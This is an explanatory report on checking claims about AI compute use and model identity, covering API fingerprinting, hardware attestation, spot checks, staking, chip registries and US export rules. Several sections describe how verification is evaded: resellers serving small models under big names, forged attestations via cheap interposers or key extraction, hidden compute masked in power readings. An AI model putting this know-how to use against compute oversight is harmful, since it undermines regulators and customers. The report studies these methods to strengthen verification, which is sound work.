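# Verifying AI compute use and model identity through attestation, staking and costly signals

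## The claims to be checked and the basic tools

AI developers make many claims that outsiders cannot easily check. Two that matter a great deal to customers and governments are how much computation a developer carries out and for what purpose, and which AI model produced a given answer. Customers, auditors, regulators and rival governments may want more assurance than the developer's word, such as a signed report from the hardware, a set of accounts for the chips, a mathematical proof, a test, or money that the developer forfeits if the claim turns out to be false.

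In the simplest case, a company pays for access to a large language model over an API, the interface through which its software sends a prompt and receives text in return. A small model costs the provider much less to run, and the returned text carries no mark of which model wrote it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited three "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They sent each service questions chosen to draw distinctive responses from particular models and compared the replies with a reference collection, a method known as fingerprinting. On two of the three services, the replies sold as GPT-5 (OpenAI's flagship of August 2025) were closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a small model whose files anyone can download. They tested 24 endpoints, each a single model name at one service, and 11 failed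 the identity check.

Zhang and colleagues do not call this proof. A fingerprint match is probabilistic, and it does not show whether the seller meant to deceive. Ordinary use would not settle which model was being served either. The third service's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B on its own, it scored 42.93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 44.61% for the real GPT-4o-mini. The gap was clear only on competition mathematics (3.33% against 14.44%).

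### Three claims

The customer wants to know that *this model produced this answer*. Governments tend to ask about the machines, and may want to know that a developer *used this much compute for this purpose* or *did not use its chips for anything else*. This last, negative claim is by far the hardest to support.

A claim of model identity can be checked only if it specifies a level of detail. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and together with its architecture they determine how it computes its answers. Two services can run the same weights at different numerical precision, since storing each weight in fewer bits (quantization) saves memory and money. They can also put different system prompts, or standing instructions, before the user's text. If a provider serves a compressed copy of the model it names, the name is accurate, but the customer may have understood it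 to mean the uncompressed version.

Compute means the computation that AI chips perform, or the chips themselves. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of enforcement methods for international agreements, notes that a legal threshold can refer to a total (FLOP) or to a speed (FLOP per second). The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses a total. It presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each running at a full speed of 10^15 operations per second, would reach that total in about twelve days, while a single chip would need over 300 years.

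A claim about compute use can include a negative claim, that no further computation took place. A developer can show that it used *at least* 10^25 FLOP on a model by handing over its training records and letting the verifier repeat parts of the run. To show that it used *no more* than that, it has to rule out any further computation, which records of the declared run can't do, however many it provides. Thresholds are usually ceilings, so regulators that enforce them usually have to verify the negative claim.

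A state can demonstrate a capability by using it, but showing that it lacks one may take a great deal of varied evidence. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can give a believable account of what one team of engineers did and still be unable to show that no other team exists. With chips, it would have to show both that its declared chips run no undeclared work and that it has no undeclared chips elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) deals only with undeclared work on a known cluster. It proposes that the verifier record a fingerprint and a time for all traffic in and out of the data centre, and that the operator later show, on request, that its declared work corresponds to that traffic. Finding hidden chips takes other methods, such as tracking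 chips from the factory onward.

The negative claim is less hopeless for compute than for most things because the supply of compute is limited. Harack and colleagues point out that the more of a known stock of chips a developer accounts for, the less remains for anything hidden. If reliable records cover 95% of what 10,000 chips could have done in a month, hidden work on those chips cannot exceed what 500 of them could do in a month. They concede that secret chip production would make this calculation misleading.

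The subtraction also depends on accurate measurements. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation a record of electricity use cannot rule out when the operator is trying to fool the auditor. Using measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips, they put the worst case at 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, so the power reading by itself may rule out very little. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 of capacity. The worst case fell to 0.059 in the most restrictive setting they considered, where the verifier had extra powers, such as re-running the declared work under observed conditions.

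### Who checks, and what they can inspect

The customer sees the least, because an API returns only text and sometimes log probabilities, which record how likely the model rated each fragment of its answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes why a provider might swap models. A smaller or compressed model frees memory and computing time, and a busy service may reroute requests without intending fraud. Asking the model for its name does not help much. When Cai and colleagues gave three other models a hidden instruction to pose as Meta's LLaMA, the name test became far less accurate on all of them. Even without that instruction, the models mostly gave only a family name and a developer, and direct questions about size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time. A provider can also learn to recognize test questions and send only those to the genuine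 model.

A regulator can get more evidence, because the law can compel a developer to keep records, admit inspectors and answer questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists four verification methods: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, reports from the hardware, and protection for whistleblowers. It also describes a scheme in which a developer notifies the authorities before a large training run and the company renting out the chips confirms the notice before granting access. Compute is easier to track than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy, because chips are physical and countable, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones. Developers object to giving inspectors direct access because they need to keep their model weights secret, since the weights are valuable and take only a moment to copy.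 This is a good reason to refuse, but a dishonest developer will also give it.

Between states, no higher authority can compel either side. Each state proves its own compliance and verifies the other's, and Harack and colleagues assume that each will cheat if it can get away with it. They also describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, because a list of every chip's location would help both an inspector and someone planning an attack. A state physically controls its own data centres and may have laboratories able to tamper with the chips inside them, which a reseller of API access probably does not have. Experts disagree widely on whether verification between states can rely on hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

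### The basic tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one number in the file produces a very different hash, and for the functions in standard use, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A developer that publishes the hash of its model's weights commits to a particular file without revealing it, and anyone who later receives a copy can check that it is the same file. A developer can commit to a false log as easily as to a true one, but it can't then rewrite the log without detection after learning which parts an inspector wants to see.

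The holder of a secret key uses it to compute a digital signature on a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. As long as the secret key stays secret, a valid signature shows that the holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. It can issue an attestation, a report of which device and software are running, signed with a key held in the hardware. The customer then relies on the chip maker's engineering instead of the provider's honesty. The slowdown can be small. Cai and colleagues served a small Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 chip and found that using the TEE reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, though by about 15% with a single request.

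Zero-knowledge proofs do not require that trust in hardware. The developer produces a mathematical proof along with the result of a computation. A verifier can check the proof, and nobody could feasibly produce a valid one for a wrong result. The proof also hides the private inputs, so a developer could show that the weights behind a published hash produced a certain answer without revealing them. The drawback is the extra computation, which Cai and colleagues call substantial for large language models.

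### Checking a sample

Few verifiers can afford to examine everything. A spot check examines a random sample of the declared work instead, for example some stretches of a training run that the verifier repeats on its own machines. Suppose a share f of the items is false. A randomly chosen item is sound with probability 1 − f, and k items chosen independently are all sound with probability (1 − f)^k. If the verifier makes no errors, the chance of finding at least one false item is

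1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, this comes to about 95%. The formula does not depend on the total number of items, so 300 checks work as well on a million items as on a hundred thousand, which is why sampling suits very large runs. A smaller f requires more checks, about 3,000 for the same confidence at f = 0.1%. A small share can still be a large amount of compute. One percent of a 10^27 FLOP training run is 10^25 FLOP, which equals the EU's threshold.

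A dishonest developer will try to break the assumptions behind random sampling. The sample must be unpredictable and drawn after the developer has committed to its records, and a provider that recognizes test questions has defeated it. Each check must also expose any false item it examines. If the checks catch only half of the false items they examine, 300 checks at f = 1% have a 78% chance of detecting at least one, instead of 95%. False alarms also accumulate over repeated tests. In a trial where Zhang and colleagues knew the true models, their fingerprinting tool wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of decisions. An honest provider that went through 30 independent tests with that error rate would have about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. Sampling also can't find work that the developer never declared, because that work isn't in the pool.

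### Three routes to credibility

These ideas have separate origins. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely. Its 59 authors thought broad ethical principles were too loose to hold developers to, and they asked for, among other things, security features in AI chips and a detailed estimate of the computing power behind a single project. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model, turned the negative claim into a plan for monitoring training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, developers would keep records tying each snapshot to a declared run, and authorities would track chips to prevent hidden stockpiles. A developer would show that it had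 not carried out a forbidden run by showing which runs it had carried out. The number of samples an inspector needs follows from the spot-check formula solved for k. Staking comes from blockchains, which are shared ledgers with no central operator. On Ethereum, which adopted staking in 2022, participants who confirm transactions lock up coins, and the network destroys part of the deposit of anyone who signs two conflicting versions of the ledger.

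A developer can use all of this in three ways. The most direct is evidence, meaning attestations, records, proofs and tests that would probably have come out differently if the claim had been false.

Another way to make a claim credible is to do something that only a dishonest party would find too damaging, which economists call a costly signal. For example, a developer whose reports are accurate can tolerate surprise inspections of its data centre, but they could ruin one that is hiding a training run. The signal is informative because inspections would harm the dishonest developer much more than the honest one. Spending a lot of money in public mainly shows that a developer is rich, and a dishonest developer may be just as rich.

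The remaining route is a forfeitable stake, an asset that the developer locks up in advance and loses if someone establishes that the claim is false. Slashing is the seizure or destruction of that asset under rules fixed beforehand. A stake can make lying unprofitable even for a developer that nobody trusts, if the stake is large enough and somebody can detect the lie. Detection is easy on Ethereum, where two conflicting signatures from the same key are complete proof of the offence. False claims about models and chips seldom leave such clear evidence. If slashing relied on a fingerprint test that wrongly flags 3% of honest endpoints, honest providers would lose stakes too, and they might reasonably decline to post any.

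## Reading a hardware attestation

Suppose a hospital wants to use a provider's language model to summarize patient records. The provider runs the model on its own server, which has an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computation. Before sending any records, the hospital wants evidence that the server runs the software the provider has published and that the provider's staff cannot read the records. The hospital can request attestations from the two chips.

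Intel's TEE for this purpose is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). It encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and keeps out the host, meaning the server's operating system and the people who administer it. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode extends this protection to the GPU but works only alongside a protected virtual machine on the processor. NVIDIA has published little more than an outline of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together much of the rest by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing them with the company's patents. Their test machine had H100 GPUs and AMD processors, but the GPU's side of the procedure should be much the same with an Intel processor.

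### One attestation from start to finish

The hospital's software acts as the verifier. It first sends a long random number that it has never used before, and both chips must include this number in their reports. Without it, the provider could run the agreed software for a day, save the reports, and keep presenting them after switching to other software.

By the time the number arrives, the chips have already measured what they loaded. Measuring a piece of software means computing its hash. TDX hashes the initial contents of the virtual machine and then locks the result. For components that load afterwards, such as the operating system, it has further registers (each a small store for one value), which software can change only by this rule:

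new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the component)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value depends on every recorded component and on their order, and a malicious program that loads late cannot return the register to an earlier value. The GPU has its own start-up sequence, which begins with code that NVIDIA fixed permanently in the chip. Each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next stage's code before running it.

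Each chip then signs a report. On the Intel side, the virtual machine requests a report of its measurements and the version of the processor's firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip). The virtual machine can add 64 bytes, which it uses for a hash of the hospital's random number together with a public key it has just generated. Intel software in a protected part of the processor signs the result. The GPU derives its signing key from a secret that NVIDIA burned into that particular chip. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU mixes this secret with measurements of its firmware, so altered firmware would produce a different key. The GPU's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and it identifies the driver and firmware versions.

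A signature is useful only if the verifier knows whose key made it. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, and certificates form a chain when the key in one signs another. The GPU's chain has five certificates, which cover the key that signed the report, the individual chip, the authority that issued the chip's identity, the chip's model, and NVIDIA itself. The provider's machine supplies them, and a corrupted driver could supply a false NVIDIA certificate, so the verifier replaces that one with a copy it already holds. Intel's processor has a similar chain ending at Intel.

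The verifier also checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate in the chain, for instance because a key leaked. NVIDIA runs an online service that reports the revocation status of each certificate. Signatures made with a leaked key are still mathematically valid, so a verifier that skipped this check would accept them.

The verifier then compares the measurements with expected values. For the GPU, it downloads NVIDIA's reference file for the driver and firmware versions in the report, checks the file's signature, and compares the hashes one by one. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. Intel has no comparable file for the virtual machine because it does not know what each provider runs there. The hospital, or an auditor it trusts, has to build the same software from published source code and calculate the hash. Cai and colleagues therefore conclude that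 attesting a model service requires open-source components and some way to distribute the hashes.

The program that checks the GPU's report can run inside the virtual machine. The hospital can rely on the result because the program is part of the software that the Intel report covers.

The hospital sends the records only after all these checks have passed, and it encrypts them with the public key from the Intel report. The matching secret key exists only inside that virtual machine, so a provider that had forwarded a genuine report from some other server could not decrypt the records on this one. The GPU likewise releases the keys for its encrypted link to the processor only after its own chain has passed, according to Asad and Grunseid (2026) in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

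### What a valid report shows

| A valid pair of reports shows | It does not show |
|---|---|
| Both devices are genuine, since each holds a key that its maker certified | Where the devices are, or who can open the case |
| Their firmware matches the makers' reference values | Whether that firmware has undiscovered flaws |
| The virtual machine started with software that has a known hash | Whether that software is any good |
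| The reports are recent, since they include the verifier's random number | What the machine did later, if nothing measured it |
| The GPU was in confidential-computing mode | How much computation it has done in total, or what the provider's other chips are doing |

The provider could write a program that secretly emails every patient record to its own staff. The chips would measure this program correctly and sign reports that pass every check against its published hash. Protection depends on someone reading the source code, and attestation then establishes that the code they read is the code that started.

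The launch measurement usually doesn't identify the model, because a server normally starts its software before loading the model's weights from disk. The attestation covers the weights only if the software hashes them as it loads them and records the result.

This procedure is much less useful to a government that wants to verify a compute ceiling than it is to the hospital. The reports contain no running total of operations, though some proposals would have chips sign receipts for their work. Even a perfect report from one server doesn't show how much computing the server beside it has done.

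### What the verifier takes on trust from the manufacturer

The verifier relies on NVIDIA at nearly every step of the GPU check. NVIDIA put the secret in the chip, signed the certificates, runs the revocation service, and publishes the expected hashes. It also wrote the firmware that takes the measurements, and outsiders cannot inspect most of that firmware. If NVIDIA certified a key that was not in any GPU, the holder of that key could produce reports that pass every check.

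Gu and colleagues could not establish which component inside the GPU produces the attestation report. NVIDIA staff attributed it to one security processor in a talk, but the company's patents attribute it to another. The researchers also made about 4.2 million reads of the GPU's control registers from the host to see what stayed visible in confidential mode. Nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what those registers do. Some of the control information passing between the CPU and GPU was also unencrypted, so the host could follow the status of commands and perhaps disturb their order. These findings don't show that the attestation is false, but they do show that a verifier has to accept much of the system without examining it.

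Governments can also put pressure on manufacturers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum essay by an employee of Ritual (a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs), explicitly speculates that Intel and AMD may keep the root secrets of the processors they ship, and that the US government could secretly order them to hand these over. A foreign government deciding whether to rely on attestations from American chips has no good way to rule this out, so even the unproven possibility is a serious objection.

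### The cost in speed

A provider might refuse attestation because it slows the service down, so the size of the slowdown matters. The early figures came from the H100, NVIDIA's previous generation. Cai and colleagues also measured the wait for the first token, or fragment of text, from Llama-3-8B. It rose from 65 to 71 milliseconds with one request and from 68 to 79 milliseconds with 64 simultaneous requests.

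Asad and Grunseid tested the newer Blackwell generation in 2026, on a server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with and without TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode. SGLang, in the table below, is an open-source program for serving language models.

| Model and hardware | Load | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one B200, standard SGLang | 64 simultaneous requests | 38.9% |
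| Qwen2.5-72B, one B200, patched SGLang | 1 to 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | None beyond measurement noise |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, one B200, standard SGLang | 16 requests; 64 requests | 2.8%; 1.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s, patched SGLang | 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s, patched SGLang | 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
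| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s, patched SGLang | 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | 14.4% |

Latency followed the same pattern. For Qwen3-8B with 64 requests, the wait for the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the time for each later token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. At the same load, Nemotron's wait for the first token rose from 1,421 to 1,454 milliseconds.

The arithmetic inside the GPU hardly slows down. The delay comes from encrypting the data and commands that pass between chips. Each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test with another serving program, vLLM, producing a token took about 185 commands, which adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds, close to the 2.28 that Asad and Grunseid measured. Standard SGLang also loses time because it copies each finished token back from the GPU while the next one is in progress, and encryption forces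 the GPU to wait for the copy. The patch moves the copying to a separate worker. With several GPUs, the system must also encrypt the traffic between them, especially while it reads the prompt, so short answers to long prompts slow down most.

Training slowed more. Each training step for a 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs took 13% longer at 16-bit precision and 24% longer at 8-bit precision. A 13% slowdown would add nearly 12 days to a 90-day run, which a developer racing competitors would be reluctant to accept.

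Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in low figures, and they did not time the attestation or the start-up of the protected machine. However, they do report some large penalties and give the settings behind each one. When a model gives long answers and the software is well configured, the loss is 1 to 3%, so a provider has little reason to refuse on grounds of speed.

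### When the attested party owns the machine

A threat model lists the attackers and attacks that a design has to withstand. Chip makers developed confidential computing mainly for customers who rent machines in someone else's data centre. Gu and colleagues summarize the combined threat model for processor and GPU. The attacker's powers include fully controlling the host's operating system, tampering with traffic between the chips, installing different GPU firmware and unplugging the GPU. The model excludes attacks that only shut the service down. It also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's packaging to probe the inside, which are difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

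These exclusions are reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. To steal one customer's data, the company's staff would have to take apart its hardware in front of their colleagues, and discovery would cost the company far more than the data is worth. The exclusions are much less reasonable when the verifier is checking the machine's owner. A provider that swaps models, or a developer that hides a training run, has unlimited time alone with its own servers and can ruin a few while practising. If the whole organization is in on the deception, it has no customer or colleague to hide from.

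In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers used equipment costing under $1,000 to forge attestations that passed the standard checks. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) report using software alone to extract the secret from which attestation keys are derived on one generation of AMD server processors, EPYC Milan.

The 2025 result means that even a small reseller of API access could plausibly cheat, because it can afford the $1,000 for the attack. Tampering with chips previously seemed to require a state with a good laboratory. The reseller would still need to own the server or have physical access to it.

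Intel and AMD both responded to the 2025 finding by saying that their products were never meant to resist such attacks, which is consistent with the limits they had already published. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a short notice named after the research, leaves the company's earlier statement on physical attacks unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD will not provide a mitigation, for the same reason. But a verifier dealing with a dishonest owner needs protection against these attacks, which neither company promises.

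The software-only attack relies on two flaws. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first as a legacy issue that the company fixed in 2021 and that current firmware prevents. AMD told Shen and Qin that the second needed no action because an attacker has to exploit the first one beforehand. This is a fair answer for a provider that wants secure machines and keeps them up to date, but it doesn't help much against a dishonest provider. Shen and Qin's central claim is that anyone with the extracted secret can forge a report for *any* firmware version, so a report from one of these processors no longer proves that its firmware is up to date. A cautious verifier could refuse to accept reports from this whole generation of processors.

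AMD sometimes issues firmware updates for problems outside its stated threat model. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), for example, describes another problem that requires physical access, and it lists updates for several generations of processors. But according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, no update can remove the weakness behind the 2025 forgeries from the affected hardware.

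### Proposed answers

One response is to keep forgers away from the hardware. The Ritual essay points out that Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control, which make tampering very hard for an outsider. But it is difficult to show a verifier that a particular server is in such a building. When the essay appeared, a TDX report from Google's cloud did not state this, so someone could run Google's published firmware on a server at home and get a report that looked the same. Microsoft's cloud adds its own certificate, but its TDX launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software, and the customer's operating system is measured through that layer.

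Intel has designed a more general solution, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre's operator signs a statement that it controls a specific processor. The tools for it had not shipped at the time of the essay. Such a statement would be quite useful against the dishonest resellers described in the previous section. A reseller that rents its servers from a large cloud company cannot open them, and the cloud company gains nothing by helping it pass off a small model as a large one. The statement would be nearly useless for checking the cloud company's own training runs, because that company employs the data centre's guards. The verifier would need its own guards or seals there.

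Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that verifiers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering rather than tamper-proof hardware. He distinguishes commercial companies, well-funded non-state groups and states as adversaries, and takes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as his model. The agency's inspectors put seals on nuclear equipment and return later to check whether anyone has broken them. A determined state could break a seal, but it would then have to explain the damage. For AI servers, the weak point is the time between visits, when forged reports could keep passing every check. A regulator that can wait three months for an answer may find this acceptable. It is less helpful to the hospital, which would learn only afterwards that its records had been exposed.

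Two rival states might inspect each other's sites jointly, with experts from both sides choosing servers at random, checking their seals and serial numbers, and watching them restart and produce new attestations. Under the spot-check formula, a random sample of 60 servers has about a 95% chance of including at least one tampered server if the operator has tampered with 5% of a large fleet, but only a 0.6% chance if it has tampered with a single server out of 10,000. Joint inspection is therefore better at catching large-scale cheating, which is the main thing a compute ceiling is meant to prevent. Inspectors also have to be able to recognize a tampered server, and the host state has to let foreign experts near machines that hold valuable weights.

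Replacing keys limits the damage after a leak. Intel processors have a factory reset that creates a new identity and invalidates the operator's earlier endorsements, so forgeries under the old identity would fail. AMD's processors derive a different attestation key for each firmware version, so an update should retire any key that leaked under the old one. This doesn't work on EPYC Milan, because Shen and Qin extracted the secret from which all the versions' keys are derived. Even after a reset, an owner who was able to extract the old key and still has the server can probably extract the new one, so replacing keys works only together with guards or seals. The manufacturer also can't revoke a leaked key until it learns of the leak, which a successful forger has good reason to hide.

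The last proposal is to use hardware from more than one maker, so that a single flaw or dishonest company is not enough to break the protection. How much this helps depends on the arrangement. The hospital already relies on two makers, but Intel vouches for the virtual machine and NVIDIA for the GPU, so a failure of either one breaks the protection. Suppose, for illustration, that each maker's attestation has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one fails is then 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, compared with 5% when relying on one maker alone.

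A false result is less likely to be accepted if two complete systems from different makers each run the same job and the verifier compares the results. A forger would have to compromise both systems, and under the same assumption the chance of that is 0.05², or 0.25%. Duplicating every job at least doubles the computation, though a verifier could duplicate only a random sample. The verifier would also have to allow for small numerical differences between chips. Duplication doesn't help keep the patient records secret, because they would now be in two places and a breach of either would expose them.

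Both calculations assume that the makers' failures are independent, but the weaknesses found in the 2025 research affected both Intel and AMD processors. A shared weakness would also affect any automated judge of disputes running on the same kinds of hardware.

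## Accounting for chips and computation

Since an attestation covers one server and does not add up its work, a regulator that enforces a compute ceiling also needs accounts for the developer's whole stock of chips. The verifier goes through six steps:

1. List the developer's chips by serial number, using the manufacturer's sales records and the developer's own inventory.
2. Confirm that the chips are where the list puts them.
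3. Calculate the most computation they could have done in the period.
4. Collect the developer's declarations of its work, with hashes that prevent it from changing the records later.
5. Check a random sample of the declared work.
6. Subtract the work that holds up from the maximum, and investigate the remainder.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe technical methods for most of these steps. They expect that a determined state could get around these methods until researchers make substantial progress.

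### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they achieve only a share of their peak, known as utilization. If the verifier assumes 40% utilization, the chips could do the following in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds):

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer declares 90% of this, and those declarations pass verification. The unexplained 10% is 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the gap continues at the same rate, the total passes the threshold after 145 days and reaches 1.2 × 10^25 by day 180. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as idle time or broken hardware, but a verifier that tolerates it allows enough hidden computation to train a model above the threshold in under half a year.

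The result depends heavily on the utilization estimate, because the hidden work is calculated as a small difference between two large numbers. In the example, the declared work equals 36% of the chips' peak, so any work the chips did beyond that is unexplained, whatever utilization the verifier assumed.

| Actual utilization | Undeclared computation in 90 days | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
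| 36% | None | Never |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 145 days |
| 45% | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 64 days |
| 50% | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 41 days |

A verifier that assumes 40% utilization sees the same 10% gap in every row. In the top row, it suspects an honest developer whose chips ran slower than expected. In the bottom row, it misses more than two-thirds of the hidden work. It could assume the highest achievable utilization, but then honest developers would always have a large gap to explain. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilization for a given workload as an open problem.

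The peak speed is also uncertain, because a typical AI chip does about twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. Kimpson and colleagues note that the energy per operation varies with the chip, its firmware and its cooling, so electricity readings would leave some error even if the verifier re-ran the declared work on its own hardware.

### Finding the chips

The calculation covers only the chips on the list. At the speed in the example, about 1,600 undeclared chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in 180 days. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025), Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes smuggled shipments ranging from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. At the same speed, 10,000 chips could perform that computation in 29 days.

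A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onward, and every later sale. Smugglers often import chips legally into a third country through a shell company, which relabels them, ships them on and disappears. The registry would still show the chips at the shell company's address, so someone also has to check the entries.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure signal delay. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a fresh message and times the reply, which the chip signs with the key in its hardware. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 150 km out and back in one millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 km. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. The owner can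 make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer.

The method has worked in a demonstration with NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to Transformer. It gives only a rough location, because signals in real networks travel more slowly than light and take detours. A circle of 750 km around Kuala Lumpur, for example, also includes Singapore. Because the check locates the signing key rather than the chip, an owner who has extracted the key, as in the attacks described in the previous section, could leave it in Malaysia and send the chip to Shenzhen.

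Chips that never entered the registry are harder to find. Ansari describes electricity monitoring and infrared imaging as ways to spot large undeclared data centres. But AI training can look much like other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and he found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. States can also use whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and espionage. Baker and colleagues consider these the methods closest to being ready for use, though their success depends on how many people know about a hidden site and how loyal those people are.

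### US rules on location and remote access

The main American proposal on chip location is the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but accounts of it conflict. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes a bill that tightens reporting but does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a press release from the House committee on China, which says the bill requires the Commerce Department to implement location verification.

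The Senate later added the act to its version of the annual defence bill. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the final package with minimal changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) says the bills under discussion would require location trackers on some chips. The act was not yet law at that point, and Congress had not released the final text, which will determine how much location checking it requires.

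Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had also built its own location software, an optional program that customers would install themselves and that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. An honest operator could use it to support a registry entry, but a smuggler would not install it.

Location checks don't prevent remote access, because a Chinese company can rent chips that never leave Malaysia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies whose headquarters, or ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another listed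 country.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with its numerical precision. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100 chips. At the speed in the example, 750 chips would take just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

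The rule requires exporters to obtain evidence of the data centre's checks on its customers and their owners, but it does not require anyone to measure what the chips compute. It also exempts computing that a customer uses exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. An operator could therefore avoid the licence requirement by claiming that its chips are used only for such systems, and neither a location check nor an ownership record can test that claim.

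The legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau previously advised that its export regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity.

### Receipts from secure hardware

Declarations would be more credible if the hardware itself produced them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG. Each AI chip and its memory would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor", which could see all the data and instructions entering or leaving the chip.

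To support a claim about compute, the guarantee processor could count the operations in a job, record hashes of the weights at the start and end, and sign the result with a key that exists only inside the enclosure. A large training run uses thousands of chips, so their guarantee processors would exchange authenticated messages and combine their records into one signed statement, for example that the run used less than a certain number of FLOP. The verifier would check this statement without learning the exact total or anything about the model's design. A set of these devices could also support the claim that nobody had ever used them to train a model above a given threshold.

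These receipts would make it much harder for a developer to overstate its declared work. The count comes from the device, so the developer can't simply invent a job. The developer could pad the total with pointless operations, but those would occupy the chips for as long as useful ones and leave no extra time for hidden work.

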